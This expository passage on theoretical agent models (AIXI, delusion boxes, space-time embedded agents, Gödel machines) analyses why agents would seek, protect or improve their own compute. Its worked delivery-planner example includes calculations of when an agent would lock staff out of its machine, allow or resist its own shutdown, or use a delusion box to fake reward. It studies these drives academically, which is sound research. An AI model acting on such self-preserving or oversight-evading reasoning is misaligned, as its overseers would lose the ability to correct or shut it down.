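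Ring and Orseau compare the survival agent with four others that have access to a "delusion box", which lets an agent replace its observations with anything it likes. An agent that seeks reward will set the box to show the maximum reward at every step. This alters only the reward signal, so the agent can still watch for threats. Its score can then fall only if the environment changes its code, so its best choices are the same as the survival agent's. Ring and Orseau argue this for a simplified case in which the agent either keeps its original code or becomes a simpleton.

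An agent that seeks to predict its observations can use the box to make them perfectly predictable. But it also needs to keep its code intact, and it can't observe the outside world through the box. To protect itself, it has to look at the real environment, where it makes prediction errors. An agent with a specific goal has a similar problem, since it can use the box to show itself that it has succeeded. It may first look for safety by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating, or it may pursue the goal in the real environment.

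The fourth agent seeks knowledge. It has no use for the box, because it can learn nothing new from the box. It still protects its code, because it must stay intelligent to keep learning, but it scores nothing for survival alone.

Protection can come to dominate an agent's behaviour, as it does for the reward-seeking agent. This agent already gets the maximum reward from each step, so it can gain more only by making sure there are more steps. As the delivery planner's machine gets faster, the planner also has more reason to protect it and less reason to speed it up. At speed 8, more speed could add at most 11.7 to the value of a round, while losing the machine would reduce that value by 88.3.

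In Ring and Orseau's model, an infinitely fast device outside the environment runs the agent's code. The agent can lose its program, but it has no processor to protect and no slowdown to worry about. According to Hibbard, the hardware in the Simpleton Gambit model also cannot be altered. Both models therefore support the case for protecting code, but the case for processors depends on calculations like the delivery planner's.

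The environment can also corrupt an agent's memory without changing its code. Orseau and Ring prove in *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* that even an agent with unlimited computing power cannot always detect such corruption. The agent can recognise some forgeries, such as a record of an action it would never have taken. But suppose the environment repeatedly lets the record grow by ten steps, deletes the last five, and alters the last observation that remains. The record always looks genuine to the agent, even though half of its experience is lost.

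A trustworthy clock would reveal the missing steps, but Orseau and Ring argue that the environment could still deceive some agents by replacing the whole record with a forgery of the right length. This works against an agent that seeks reward or correct predictions, because its actions eventually become predictable enough to forge, but it can't work indefinitely against an agent that seeks knowledge, because its actions stay unpredictable.

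Hibbard suggests a more hopeful case, in which the agent has a small amount of memory that the environment can neither read nor change. The agent can keep secret keys there and use them to compute a short code for each block of its ordinary memory. If anything alters a block, its code no longer matches. The agent then has a particular reason to protect the secure memory, which may take far fewer resources than protecting all its memory.

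### When protection does not pay

Hibbard objects to calling self-protection a drive or a goal, because an agent that maximises utility will protect itself only if doing so raises its expected utility. In several situations, protecting itself would not raise the delivery planner's expected utility.

An agent with a short horizon has little to protect. With ten rounds left, a 1 per cent risk is an expected loss of only 4.8, so the fireproof cabinet isn't worth buying for more than that. The same is true for a planner with a hundred rounds left that gives each round 10 per cent less weight than the one before. The office machine also isn't worth protecting when each second of delay costs 12, because planning on it then gains nothing.

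Cheap replacement has a similar effect. If the office can install an equally good machine for 20 before the next round, a 1 per cent risk of failure costs only 0.2 on average. But a planner that has stopped running can't order a replacement, so it has to arrange one in advance or have good reason to expect that somebody else will.

The planner also has no reason to prevent a shutdown if a better program will take over. Suppose the office wants to replace it with a planner that is twice as fast and makes each round worth 67.0. If the new program is faulty, the vans will wait 11.5 seconds for a useless route, and each round will be worth −23.0. If nobody would correct the fault, the old planner should allow the shutdown only when it puts the probability that the new program works at 79 per cent or more.

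Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, examine agents that approve a change to themselves only if they can find a proof in its favour. Logic limits how far a system can reason about itself. If the agent's rules for reasoning about its modified successors are too powerful, they become inconsistent, and it may approve obviously bad changes. If they are too weak, it can't approve even obviously good ones, so it might keep protecting its current form when a better successor is available.

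Protection can also cause a greater loss than it prevents. A 1 per cent chance that corruption will ruin all hundred rounds is an expected loss of 80. Calculating every route twice on the same machine would halve the planner's effective speed and lose 2,450 over the hundred rounds. Even a one-second test before each round would lose 200. A test at night delays no parcels, so it can be worth running even though it might not catch a fault until the end of the day.

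Some protective measures create a new risk. If the planner locked the office staff out of its machine, it would remove a 1 per cent chance that somebody would switch it off by mistake, an expected gain of 47.8. But if the lock raised by 2 percentage points the chance that the firm would scrap the planner, the expected loss would be 95.6, and the planner would do better to leave the machine unlocked.

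## What models that place the agent outside the world leave out

The delivery planner's reasons to stop early, seek speed and guard its machine depend on two facts in its model: planning takes time, during which the parcels lose value, and it happens on a machine that can change. A model can leave out either fact, and the usual Cartesian models leave out both.

### When waiting costs nothing

Suppose the parcels keep their full value however long they stand in the yard. At processor speed s, planning for t seconds is then worth

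V(t) = 100(1 − exp(−st/10))

This approaches 100 at every speed. A slow machine takes longer to get there, but the planner's utility function no longer counts the wait. The value of faster hardware shrinks with the cost of delay:

| Cost of delay, per second | Net value at speed 1 | Net value at speed 8 | Gain from the faster machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 47.8 | 88.3 | 40.5 |
| 1 | 67.0 | 93.3 | 26.3 |
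| 0.1 | 94.4 | 99.0 | 4.6 |
| 0.01 | 99.2 | 99.9 | 0.7 |
| 0 | approaches 100 | approaches 100 | 0 |

If delay carries no penalty, extra processors and faster code are also worthless, since they only shorten the wait. Because every further second improves the route a little, the formula has no best stopping time, and a planner that followed it would never send out the vans.

The agent still has a reason to protect the machine, and that reason becomes stronger. A round is worth nearly 100 with the machine and 0 without it, so a 1 per cent risk of losing the machine before a hundred rounds is an expected loss of 100, compared with 47.8 when each second of delay subtracts 2. A model can remove this reason too only by placing the machine outside the world.

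### Policies that arrive ready-made

The standard model of a series of decisions is the Markov decision process. It lists the possible states of the world, the actions available in each, the probability p(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′, and the reward r(s, a). An optimal policy chooses

π*(s) = argmaxₐ [ r(s, a) + γ · Σ p(s′ | s, a) · V*(s′) ]

The sum is over all possible next states, and V*(s′) is the highest expected total of later rewards that any policy can achieve from s′. The number γ, which is below 1, gives later rewards less weight.

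This equation defines the policy but doesn't give a way to compute it. A round with 20 stops has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible orders, and a program that checked a million a second would need about 77,000 years to check them all. Better methods exist, but they take time too. In the Markov decision process, the optimal policy sends the van to the right stop at step one. Any search that produced the policy took place before the process began, on a machine that its states don't include. The theorems on power-seeking, which concern optimal policies, make the same assumption.

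*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) discusses a simpler case in which the agent knows its deterministic environment completely. If there are finitely many actions, inputs and cycles, analysing every possible behaviour in advance will reveal the best policy. Hutter finds it unremarkable that this is so easy, because assuming a known environment "has trivialized everything".

A designer can include the office computer in the model's state, as working, broken or sold. This alone changes little, because in the model the policy doesn't run on that computer. If a dealer offers the planner 10 for it, and no reward or later state depends on it, the optimal policy is to sell. A real planner that followed this policy would gain 10 once and then lose 47.8 every round.

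### AIXI

Hutter's AIXI has to learn about its environment, but its thinking still uses up no resources. Hutter models the agent and the environment as two computers joined by two tapes. The agent writes an action on one tape. The environment reads it and writes an observation and a reward on the other, and the agent reads these before the next cycle begins. Each computer calculates on its own work tape, which the other cannot read or alter.

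AIXI considers every program q that might be running on the environment's side. Write ℓ(q) for the length of q in bits, and U(q, a₁…aₘ) for what q outputs in response to the actions a₁ to aₘ. AIXI gives each possible history of observations o and rewards r the weight

w = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)), summed over all q for which U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ

A program that is three bits shorter than another therefore counts eight times as much. If m is the last cycle, the action rule for cycle k, in the form that Demski and Garrabrant give it, is

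aₖ = argmax[aₖ] Σ[oₖrₖ] … max[aₘ] Σ[oₘrₘ] (rₖ + … + rₘ) · w

The square brackets show what each operation ranges over. AIXI adds up the rewards in each possible future and multiplies the total by that future's weight. It then works backwards from the last cycle, choosing the best action at each of its turns and summing over the possible responses at each of the environment's turns.

The rule has no term for the time or machinery this calculation needs. No computer could carry out the calculation, but it delays nothing in the model because the next cycle begins only after AIXI has acted. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) notes that predicting the effects of actions can require extensive computation even when the environment has a short description, and the ideal policy does not account for this.

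Hutter illustrates the omission with an RSA-encrypted message. Anyone with the public key has all the information needed to read the message, but must first find the two prime factors of a very large number, which can take an enormous amount of computation. The task is easy for AIXI because there is so little left to learn. AIXI would therefore have no reason to acquire computers for it, while an embedded agent that needed to read the message would have a strong one. Hutter deliberately separated information from computation, and considers this one of the key insights that made an elegant theory possible.

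Hutter also describes a computable variant, AIXItl. It considers only programs for choosing actions that are at most l bits long, run for at most t steps per cycle and come with a proof that their estimates of future reward are never too high. Running all the candidates takes about t · 2ˡ steps per cycle. If l is 100 and each program runs for a microsecond, one cycle lasts about 40 quadrillion years. This agent's computation is limited, but the designer fixes both limits and no action can raise them.

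According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), some algorithms approximate AIXI from below and are guaranteed to improve with more compute and running time, though they are still impractical. The utility of such an algorithm rises with its resources, a relationship that disappears in AIXI itself.

### Histories that stop

Because AIXI is outside the environment, it also cannot believe that physical damage would impair its own calculation. A program q may describe a fire burning a server rack in a depot, but not the fire slowing AIXI's calculation, causing errors in it or ending it, because that calculation takes place on a tape that q cannot access.

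AIXI does, however, have hypotheses in which its inputs stop. Some programs produce no more output after a certain point, so the probabilities of the possible next inputs can add up to less than 1. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the shortfall as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying. They prove that a reward-maximising agent treats this kind of death exactly like a state in which it receives a reward of 0 for ever. An agent that knows its environment will therefore avoid certain death if its other rewards are positive, and seek it if they are negative.

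In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) give an example with two actions. One always yields a reward of 1. The other yields 2, but each time it has an even chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. With weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on for successive cycles, always choosing the safe action is worth 1 and always choosing the risky one is worth 2/3. Subtracting 1 from both rewards makes the safe action worth 0 and the risky one 1/3, so the agent should then take the risk. The preference reverses only because the reward for death stays at 0 instead of also falling by 1.

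AIXI could therefore have a reason to prevent a fire in the rack if it gave enough weight to programs in which a fire ends its inputs. This reason is much narrower than the delivery planner's, because it does not cover a processor that runs at half speed or produces useless routes. It also depends on where the designer puts the zero of the reward scale.

An agent also has difficulty learning from experience about risks to its own survival. Martin and colleagues prove that surviving a risk makes AIXI more confident that its environment is safe. Suppose it starts out giving equal probability to a safe environment and one that kills it with a probability of 1 per cent per cycle. After 100 cycles it gives the dangerous environment a probability of 27 per cent, and after 500 cycles 0.7 per cent, even if that environment is the real one. If it never takes the dangerous action, its belief doesn't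 change. The delivery planner could become overconfident in the same way if it relied only on its own history. But its model represents it as running on an ordinary office computer, so it can also learn from the failures of other people's computers.

The shortfall in probability arises because no algorithm can separate the programs that keep making predictions from those that stop. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that it tends to match a real chance of death, and they consider it just as natural to interpret the shortfall as complete ignorance about what comes next.

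### What a Cartesian agent can still want

These models can still represent the value of money and energy, because both are ordinary parts of the environment. A planner outside the world still needs fuel for its vans. It can also value a computer if it uses the computer for something other than its own thinking. It might earn money by hiring out a server, or consult a traffic database for facts it doesn't know. Demski and Garrabrant's video-game player, Alexei, may seek information to rule out games he might be playing, so he could have a use for a telephone directory but never for a calculator.

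A computer can also act when the agent cannot. If a Cartesian planner can send only one message an hour, it may want a program at the depot that redirects the vans every second, and it may be willing to pay for a fast processor to run it. Such an agent could acquire a great deal of compute because it cannot act often enough, but it would no longer have this reason if it could send a message every second itself.

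### A fixed price for thought

Ordinary metareasoning restores the reason to stop early by assigning a fixed penalty to each computation, but the agent has to take that penalty as given. If each second of delay carries a penalty of 2, each of the delivery planner's operations carries a penalty of 2 on the office machine and 0.25 on a machine eight times as fast. Using a model that contains only the penalty of 2, the planner can work out that it should stop after 16 operations, but not that a different machine would lower the penalty for each operation.

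*Artificial Agency Program* (2026) outlines a more flexible model of an embedded agent. The agent incurs a penalty for its computation, measured for example in tokens of deliberation or learning updates, and has a limited capacity for computation at each step. This capacity can be "dynamic and agent-controllable". An action can then be worth taking because it leaves the agent better able to think.

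### Putting the processor into the state

Lin's model of planning, in which a state combines the situation in the world, s, with the contents of the planning program's memory, χ, needs one more component to include such actions. Let h describe the hardware, including its speed, the number of processors and whether it works. In each second, the agent takes an action a, which may be to go on thinking, and the three components change with probability

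P(s′, χ′, h′ | s, χ, h, a) = T(s′ | s, a) · H(h′ | h, s, a) · B(χ′ | χ, h, a)

T describes how the world changes, for example as flowers wilt. H describes how the hardware changes, which may be because the agent has rented a faster processor or because the building is on fire. B describes how far the program gets with its planning, which depends on the speed and condition of the hardware. The value of a state is

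V(s, χ, h) = maxₐ [ r(s, χ, a) + Σ P(s′, χ′, h′ | s, χ, h, a) · V(s′, χ′, h′) ]

The reward depends on χ because the vans follow whatever route the program has found when they leave.

Each factor gives the agent different reasons to value computing resources. If the agent loses nothing in s while it thinks, it has no reason to hurry. If H doesn't depend on a, the agent cannot influence its hardware, and the model reduces to metareasoning on a fixed machine. If B doesn't depend on h, a better processor makes no difference to planning, and the agent will sell its computer to the dealer for 10. To model an agent that can rewrite its own code, a designer can add the program as a fourth component and let some actions replace it.

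The model also covers cases in which thinking affects the machine. Suppose the planner can overclock the office computer (run it above its rated speed). The computer then has speed 2 for one round, which adds 19.2 to the value of that round, but the heat adds 1 percentage point to the chance that it fails permanently afterwards. Each later round is worth 47.8 more with the computer than without it, so the planner loses an average of 0.478 per later round. It should overclock only if 40 or fewer rounds remain. The planner could not represent this choice if thinking carried a fixed penalty.

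### An agent that models its own machinery

*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) is mainly about agents that tamper with their own observations, but Hibbard also points out that the usual framework leaves out the agent's physical implementation. An agent might change its implementation to gain computing resources, or to become better at observing and acting. Hibbard suggested that the agent's model of the environment should include this implementation, so that the agent could evaluate such changes.

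In the same paper, Hibbard proves that an agent without such a model never switches policies, which explains why it sees nothing to gain from better code. At each step, the agent chooses both an action and the policy it will use next. It can calculate exactly what each combination is worth, the environment cannot read or change its program, and the agent switches policies only for a strict improvement. Another policy could do better at some later point only by choosing a better action there, and the agent's present policy already chooses the best action at every point.

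An agent with limited resources can only approximate these calculations, so better code or hardware could help it. But Hibbard argues in the 2015 book that the agent would struggle to evaluate such improvements. It can't use its present computer to work out everything it would decide with a better one, because "the environment won't wait" while it calculates.

Hibbard's answer is a self-modelling agent, which records its past actions and the utility that followed each, then fits a model to predict the value of its next action. For example, a planner that had run several rounds at each speed would find that rounds at speed 1 were worth about 47.8 on average and those at speed 2 about 67.0. It could then value the extra speed at 19.2 without simulating any of the routes that a faster machine would find. Hibbard cites a similar relationship in chess, where a program's search depth predicts its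 rating well enough to estimate an improved program's strength before anyone builds it.

This method requires some experience of hardware changes. It works better for speed than for survival, since an agent's record contains no complete failures of its own machine. *From Grind to Grasp* compares entire courses of action instead. Its "work-bounded" agents count reading observations, selecting computations and updating beliefs as work, and they may build a resource to support later decisions. The comparison includes the computation needed to choose what to build and keep.

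### Predicting actions along with observations

Another way to bring AIXI into its world is to let its hypotheses predict its actions. Standard AIXI predicts only observations and rewards, and treats its actions as coming from outside. Wyeth and Hutter studied a version called joint AIXI, in which actions and observations belong to a single predicted sequence. If the agent takes an action that one hypothesis predicted and another did not, it therefore gives the first hypothesis more weight.

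This can prevent joint AIXI from learning even a trivial environment. Wyeth and Hutter consider one in which the reward is a copy of the agent's last action, either 0 or 1. They prove that for some sequences of actions, joint AIXI never learns to predict the reward reliably, although standard AIXI would. No computer program could generate such a sequence, and the proof assumes that an adversary chooses the actions. Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether joint AIXI would ever choose such a sequence itself.

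Wyeth and Hutter also report that joint AIXI learns to predict any deterministic environment, whatever actions an adversary picks, if it rescales its probabilities so that they always add up to 1. They doubt that this extends to environments that involve chance, but the problem is open. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) adds that joint AIXI is probably not lower semicomputable, which means that no program could approach its probabilities step by step from below.

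Even a successful joint AIXI would have no reason to want a faster computer. Its hypotheses cover its actions but not the computation that chooses them, and its definition still assumes it has the best policy without having to compute it. Wyeth and Hutter find a similar limitation in reflective AIXI, which they otherwise consider an excellent approach to embeddedness. Reflective AIXI uses an idealised device called a reflective oracle to reason about agents as powerful as itself. Because its computation is unlimited, it is unclear how it would treat improvements to itself. Orseau and Ring's embedded model, in which the environment computes the agent, departs further from AIXI.

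The table compares the reasons that each model gives an agent.

| Reason | Optimal policy without a model of its own hardware | AIXI | Metareasoning at a fixed price | Model with the processor in the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop thinking early | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Get a faster processor | Only as a tool | Only as a tool | Only as a tool | Yes |
| Add processors | Only as tools | Only as tools | Only as tools | Yes, if the work can be divided |
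| Improve its own code | No | No | Partly, by preparing before a search | Yes, if the state includes the code |
| Protect its hardware | Only as a tool | As a tool, or if damage would end its inputs | Only as a tool | Yes |

### Can designers add what is missing?

A defender of Cartesian models can point out that the model with the processor in its state is itself a Markov decision process. Since the format can represent hardware, the fault may lie with designers who leave it out. Ramstedt and Pal made a similar fix when they added the action already under way to the state of a real-time problem.

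Hutter adds that some reasons may appear even if nobody writes them in. A robot earns less reward when its hardware malfunctions, so in trying to maximise reward it will also maintain itself. But Hutter notes that a robot may work perfectly until its battery is nearly empty and then stop for good, which leaves it too little time to learn that it should have recharged. Someone therefore has to build in some ability to survive, like the reflexes animals have.

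Size is another obstacle. A planning program with one megabyte of memory has about 2 to the power of 8 million possible memory states, and χ has to distinguish them all. MIRI points out that an agent that modelled itself in every detail would need a self-model as big as the whole agent. In practice, a designer has to replace χ with a summary. For the delivery planner, the summary can be a single number, the quality of its current route, because somebody already knows how quickly that quality improves. A program that works on unfamiliar problems may have no such summary.

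The larger model also repeats the original assumption one level up. Its equation defines the best policy for thinking, acting and managing hardware, but doesn't count the computation needed to find that policy. This does little harm if an engineer finds the policy before the planner starts work, but if the planner has to find it while the parcels wait, the model again leaves out part of the delay.

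MIRI defends idealised models in general because a model that nobody could run can still help a theorist understand a phenomenon that also occurs in practical systems. It adds that whatever makes a model impractical sometimes also makes it too different from the phenomenon of interest. Unlimited computation has this effect when the phenomenon is an agent's interest in compute. A Cartesian model is adequate for a route planner running on a machine that nobody will change. But it predicts that an agent will treat its own hardware the same way whatever its goal, because in the model the agent's thinking doesn't depend on that hardware.

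The prediction is least reliable for an agent that learns its own model of the world. Suppose the designers leave the server room out of the delivery planner's model, but the planner learns from the depot's records that good routes are ready sooner on days when the room is cool. The planner then has a reason to pay for cooling, even though its designers never gave it one.

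## Models in which the world runs the agent

A designer who adds the processor to the planner's state still has to decide which parts of the machine to include. In 2012, Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring eliminated that decision with a model in which the environment carries out everything the agent does, including running its program.

### From shared storage to shared computation

Orseau and Ring, in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, build the model in two stages. In the first, which extends their 2011 work on mortality, the environment stores the agent's program and memory and can change both. Actions and observations need no separate channel, because the environment can read and write the agent's memory directly. Unlike AIXI, such an agent can predict that people will give it new sensors or better code. But at this stage, an infinitely fast device outside the environment still runs the program.

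The second stage removes that device. The environment now carries out the agent's program just as it moves vans and wilts flowers, and it determines how much computing the agent gets done in each step. Write π₁ for the initial program and πₜ for the agent's condition at step t. Let ρ be the probability of each next condition, u the utility of the history so far and γₜ the weight given to step t. The value of a history is

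V(π₁…πₜ₋₁) = Σ ρ(πₜ | π₁…πₜ₋₁) · [γₜ · u(π₁…πₜ) + V(π₁…πₜ)]

where the sum runs over every possible πₜ. The best agent is

π* = argmax V(π₁), over all programs π₁ of at most l bits

Neither formula has a term for actions. Sending out a van and renting a processor are both changes in what the environment does next, and they raise a program's value only through u. After the first step, Orseau and Ring allow πₜ to cover the whole environment, so u can score either parcels on a doorstep or the contents of a memory chip.

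The limit of l bits applies only to the initial program. It represents how much code the programmers are prepared to write, and without it the best program might be infinitely long. From the second step on, the agent can grow or spread to other machines if the environment lets it.

Suppose two versions of the delivery planner both fit within l bits. One plans on the office machine and yields a net value of 44.8 per round after rent. The other has an extra instruction to rent a machine of speed 4 first, and yields 68.0. The second scores higher because the environment runs its planning faster. For the same reason, a version that moves its files out of a burning building would outscore one that stays. Orseau and Ring count an agent's ability to improve the physical device that computes it as an advantage of the model. The model therefore gives an agent reasons to seek and guard compute, as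 long as ρ describes a world in which hardware affects results.

Their own example uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on or off depending on their eight neighbours. The agent is a block of cells, and its utility is 1 as long as a certain pattern inside the block, its "heart", survives. Small moving patterns called gliders can arrive from outside and destroy the heart. The best initial block is the one whose heart survives longest on average, and it may have to detect gliders and dodge them. The cells that detect them are as fragile as the heart, so the block has to protect those cells too.

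### Who chooses the program?

Demski and Garrabrant object that this definition relies on a kind of super-intelligent designer, who studies reality from outside and then places an agent in it. An embedded agent cannot step outside the universe to work out how it should think. The objection matters for compute because the definition ignores the time and computing resources the designer would need. There are more than 10³⁰ programs of 100 bits, and the designer compares all of them over their entire futures before the first parcel loses any value.

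Orseau and Ring concede that only the processes that define the initial program, such as its programmers, exercise genuine choice, since the agent's later choices are results of the environment's computation. They add that the programmers are part of the environment too, but this doesn't explain how the programmers can find the program.

Fallenstein and Soares have a better reply, which is that the same formula describes the goal of an agent already in the world and deciding what its next version should be. Such an agent treats its future versions as ordinary parts of the environment, so it can compare a complete redesign with leaving its code alone, using the same tools for both. The delivery planner could do this at night with a handful of candidate programs. It could only estimate their values, and a planner that spent too long estimating would have a low value under the formula, because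 that time also counts against it in the environment.

The formula therefore works as a standard for scoring programs, as bounded optimality does. By this standard, programs that acquire or protect compute can score higher than programs that don't. But the best program need not represent why compute helps. A planner with a fixed instruction to rent a machine of speed 4, for example, has no model of its own thinking. Orseau and Ring say that the best program may or may not deal with self-reference, depending on what is best in its environment.

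### A machine that proves its improvements

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes an agent that does evaluate changes to itself. It runs for a lifetime of T cycles, which it may or may not know in advance, and its hardware keeps a running count of the cycles. One part of its software deals with the environment. Another part searches for proofs about the machine, starting from standard mathematics and a set of axioms:

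- Hardware axioms describe how each instruction changes the machine's memory from one cycle to the next.
- Reward axioms give the cost of each instruction and output, and the value of rewarding inputs.
- Environment axioms describe what is known about how the outside world responds.
- Initial-state axioms record what the memory contained at the start, including the software.
- Utility axioms define the goal, which is typically the expected total reward from the present cycle to cycle T.

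The machine can rewrite any of its software, including the proof searcher, but only after it has proved a statement of the form

u(switch to the new code at time t₁) > u(do not switch at time t₁)

If the machine doesn't switch, it keeps searching and may find something better. The right-hand side includes the value of whatever it would find. If the axioms are consistent, a proof therefore shows that switching now is better than waiting for any alternative.

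Suppose the delivery planner is a Gödel machine with a hundred rounds left. It searches for proofs while the vans are on the road, so the search delays no parcels. It has found a rewrite that doubles its planning speed, which is worth 19.2 per round. Installing any rewrite takes 60 seconds, during which the parcels lose 120 in value. The axioms also imply that ten rounds from now the search will find a second rewrite that makes planning four times as fast as today and is worth 32.2 per round.

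| Choice | Gain over the present code |
|---|---|
| Install the first rewrite now and delete the proof searcher | 1,796 |
| Keep searching, and install only the second rewrite | 2,779 |
| Install the first rewrite now, keep searching, and install the second later | 2,851 |

The first rewrite passes the test by 72 if it keeps the searcher, but fails if it deletes the searcher, even though that version is much better than the present code. If each installation took 100 seconds, the first rewrite would gain 192 over the ten rounds but lose 200, so the planner should wait.

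The proof must also be found in time. Suppose it compares switching and not switching at exactly 9:00. A built-in routine checks whether it can still set the switch before 9:00. If so, it sets the switch, waits until 9:00 has passed and hands control to the new code. Otherwise, the proof is useless and the search continues.

In one of Schmidhuber's examples, a machine controls an agent whose fridge is empty at 8 p.m., and the shops close at 8:30. The machine has no time to work out the best route to the supermarket, but it may be able to prove that setting off is better than going hungry, and leave the details for later. In another, a machine with a lifetime of 100 years might prove that it should spend ten of them building faster hardware. If its reward is proportional to its speed and it gets none while building, the new hardware must be more than 11 per cent faster to make up for the lost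 years.

A Gödel machine clearly has reasons to stop thinking early and to improve its code. Its reasons to acquire more hardware are less clear. Schmidhuber sees no reason why the machine should not add to its hardware, while Orseau and Ring say that, as defined, it can neither predict nor control changes to the device that runs it. These claims are compatible because the machine could build a second computer in its environment and send work to it, even though the rule by which its own processor changes its memory is fixed.

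The machine can have a reason to keep running, because its lifetime can depend on its actions, as with a robot that dies if its tank runs dry or it falls off a cliff. But the basic hardware axioms don't account for a processor that overheats and slows down or starts to make mistakes, which leaves a similar gap in the machine's reasons to protect itself. Schmidhuber suggests a probabilistic version that allows for errors, and thinks it may be the most realistic approach because all physical hardware is error-prone.

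### Improvements without proofs

Finding a proof can take an enormous amount of computation. The initial searcher divides its time among proof techniques, which are programs that write proofs, and gives shorter ones more time. In a language with only two instructions, each extra instruction halves a technique's share. A technique of 40 instructions gets about a trillionth of the time, so one that would take a microsecond on its own may take two weeks or more. The machine can speed up the searcher, but only after it finds a proof that doing so is worthwhile.

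Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, show that an agent that accepts only proven improvements must miss infinitely many real ones, even if everything it can prove is true. To prove that a new program succeeds where the old one fails, the agent may have to prove that the old one would never succeed, however long it ran. Some real improvements have no proof, because a computer can list every provable improvement but no computer can list every real one.

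An agent can instead test each candidate for a limited number of steps. Moser and colleagues prove that this always finds an improvement if a finite list of candidates contains one, where "improvement" means a better score on the limited test. Repeated updates can raise that score while making the agent worse. Suppose a program can do ten tasks, all too slowly for the test, so it scores 0. Each update makes one task fast enough to pass and breaks another slow one. After five updates, the score has risen from 0 to 5, but the program can do only five tasks. Moser and colleagues recommend occasionally repeating the evaluation with a higher step limit. A self-improving agent can therefore also use extra compute to check its own updates.

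Fallenstein and Soares point out that a Gödel machine also has trouble approving a successor that uses the same axioms. It would first have to show that whatever the successor proves is true. This would require proving its own axioms consistent, which no consistent system of this kind can do. One partial solution is a series of proof systems, each of which can prove the one below it consistent. Each rewrite moves the agent down one level, so an agent that starts at level seven can rewrite itself only seven times.

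Giving the agent an axiom that its successors are trustworthy is worse. Suppose the agent wants somebody to press a button and doesn't care when. It reasons that it need not press the button now, because its next version will either press it or find a proof that a later version will. Every version reasons the same way, so none of them ever presses the button.

*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) says that nobody had a feasible way to implement the Gödel machine until agents based on powerful language models arrived. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes a system of such agents that rewrite their own code and keep an archive of earlier versions to build on. The system replaces the Gödel machine's proof with tests on programming tasks. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) reports that the system's score on a set of real software problems rose from 20 to 50 per cent. The agents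 could not change their underlying language model or the procedure that chose which versions to develop further, so the gain came from better code around a fixed model.

### An automaton inside a universal computer

Lewandowski and colleagues make the agent part of an environment that is itself a computer. The environment can run any algorithm, and each part of it changes according to the same local rule, as in the Game of Life. The agent is an automaton that occupies a finite region, which limits its capacity. The region holds the agent's inputs, outputs and internal state. One step of the agent may take the environment several steps, so the agent generally can't observe and respond as fast as the environment changes.

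They propose a goal for such an agent, which they call interactivity. Let K(x) be the length of the shortest program that outputs x, and K(x | y) the length of the shortest program that outputs x when given y. The interactivity of the agent over the next T steps is

I = K(future behaviour) − K(future behaviour | past behaviour)

Behaviour here means the sequence of the agent's inputs and outputs. An agent that always does the same thing has interactivity near zero, because a very short program describes its future. So does an agent that tosses coins, because its past doesn't help to predict its future. But suppose an agent repeats a random 1,000-bit string that it produced earlier. Describing the string from scratch takes about 1,000 bits, and copying it from the past takes very few, so the interactivity is close to 1,000. An agent with only 500 bits of memory could not repeat the string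 without outside help.

Lewandowski and colleagues prove that the same limit holds in general. If C is an agent's capacity and α is a fraction below 1, the highest interactivity it can reach lies between

αC − constant and C + constant

The upper limit holds because an agent's capacity restricts how complex its behaviour can be. The lower limit comes from an agent that uses one part of its memory to store its past and another to search through all the possible futures of a smaller automaton. The paper also proves that an agent with this goal does worse if it ever stops learning.

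An agent that seeks interactivity can always use more capacity, whereas the delivery planner cannot gain more than 100 per round however large its computer is. The interactivity-seeking agent would therefore have a lasting reason to enlarge and protect its region. But the theorem only compares agents of different sizes, and doesn't include a way for any of them to grow. It also provides no reason to seek speed, because interactivity doesn't depend on how long a computation takes. The exhaustive search in the proof could run for centuries between actions without lowering the score. The argument also depends on an unusual goal. Lewandowski and colleagues speculate that an agent able to sustain high interactivity could learn any less demanding behaviour, including behaviour that earns other rewards.

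No program can calculate K in general, so the experiments used prediction errors instead. A simple linear predictor forecast the agent's own actions. One copy of the predictor stayed frozen while another kept learning, and the agent's score was the frozen copy's squared errors minus the learning copy's. To score well, the agent had to keep doing things it could not yet predict but could quickly learn to predict. Each action was a list of 1,000 numbers, and the agent observed only its own last action and planned ten steps ahead.

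The agents were neural networks with up to four layers. Networks with a standard nonlinear design (ReLU) could not sustain their interactivity, and their actions had no predictable structure. Linear networks sustained it, and their actions followed a gradually changing wave. Adding layers to the linear networks raised their interactivity a great deal, while widening the layers raised it slightly. Part of the difference between the ReLU and linear networks may come from the training method, because planning ten steps ahead with four layers is like training a forty-layer network, which can be unstable. The researchers chose the size of every network, so the results measure how much capacity helps with this goal but include no case of an agent seeking more.

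### Predicting one's own thinking

An agent that reasons about its hardware needs some model of its thinking, though it has no room for a complete one. Its code is easier to model than the rest, since Schmidhuber observes that a program can include a routine that prints the whole program. A machine can therefore have an exact description of its own software.

The machine's current state is harder to capture because it changes while the machine reads it. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, the machine starts reading part of its memory at cycle 7,770,000 and ends up with a fact about cycle 7,775,555, because the reading and its preliminary checks take 5,555 cycles. Some values change so quickly that the machine can't read them, though it may be able to deduce them.

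Knowing the code also doesn't reveal what it will output. Schmidhuber notes that running a program is sometimes the fastest way to find out. No faster method can work in every case, because a planner that could always predict its own decision could then do the opposite. MIRI calls this kind of uncertainty "logical uncertainty". Halpern and Pass give the example of a person who is given a large number and can't tell whether it is prime.

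Knowing its decision too early can even harm an agent. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that can take either $5 or $10 and looks for proofs about its own code to decide which is better. In logic, an "if" statement counts as true whenever its condition is false. So if the agent is going to take the $5, the statement "if I take the $10, I get nothing" is true. With enough time to search, the agent finds a proof of this statement and takes the $5 because of it, which makes the statement true.

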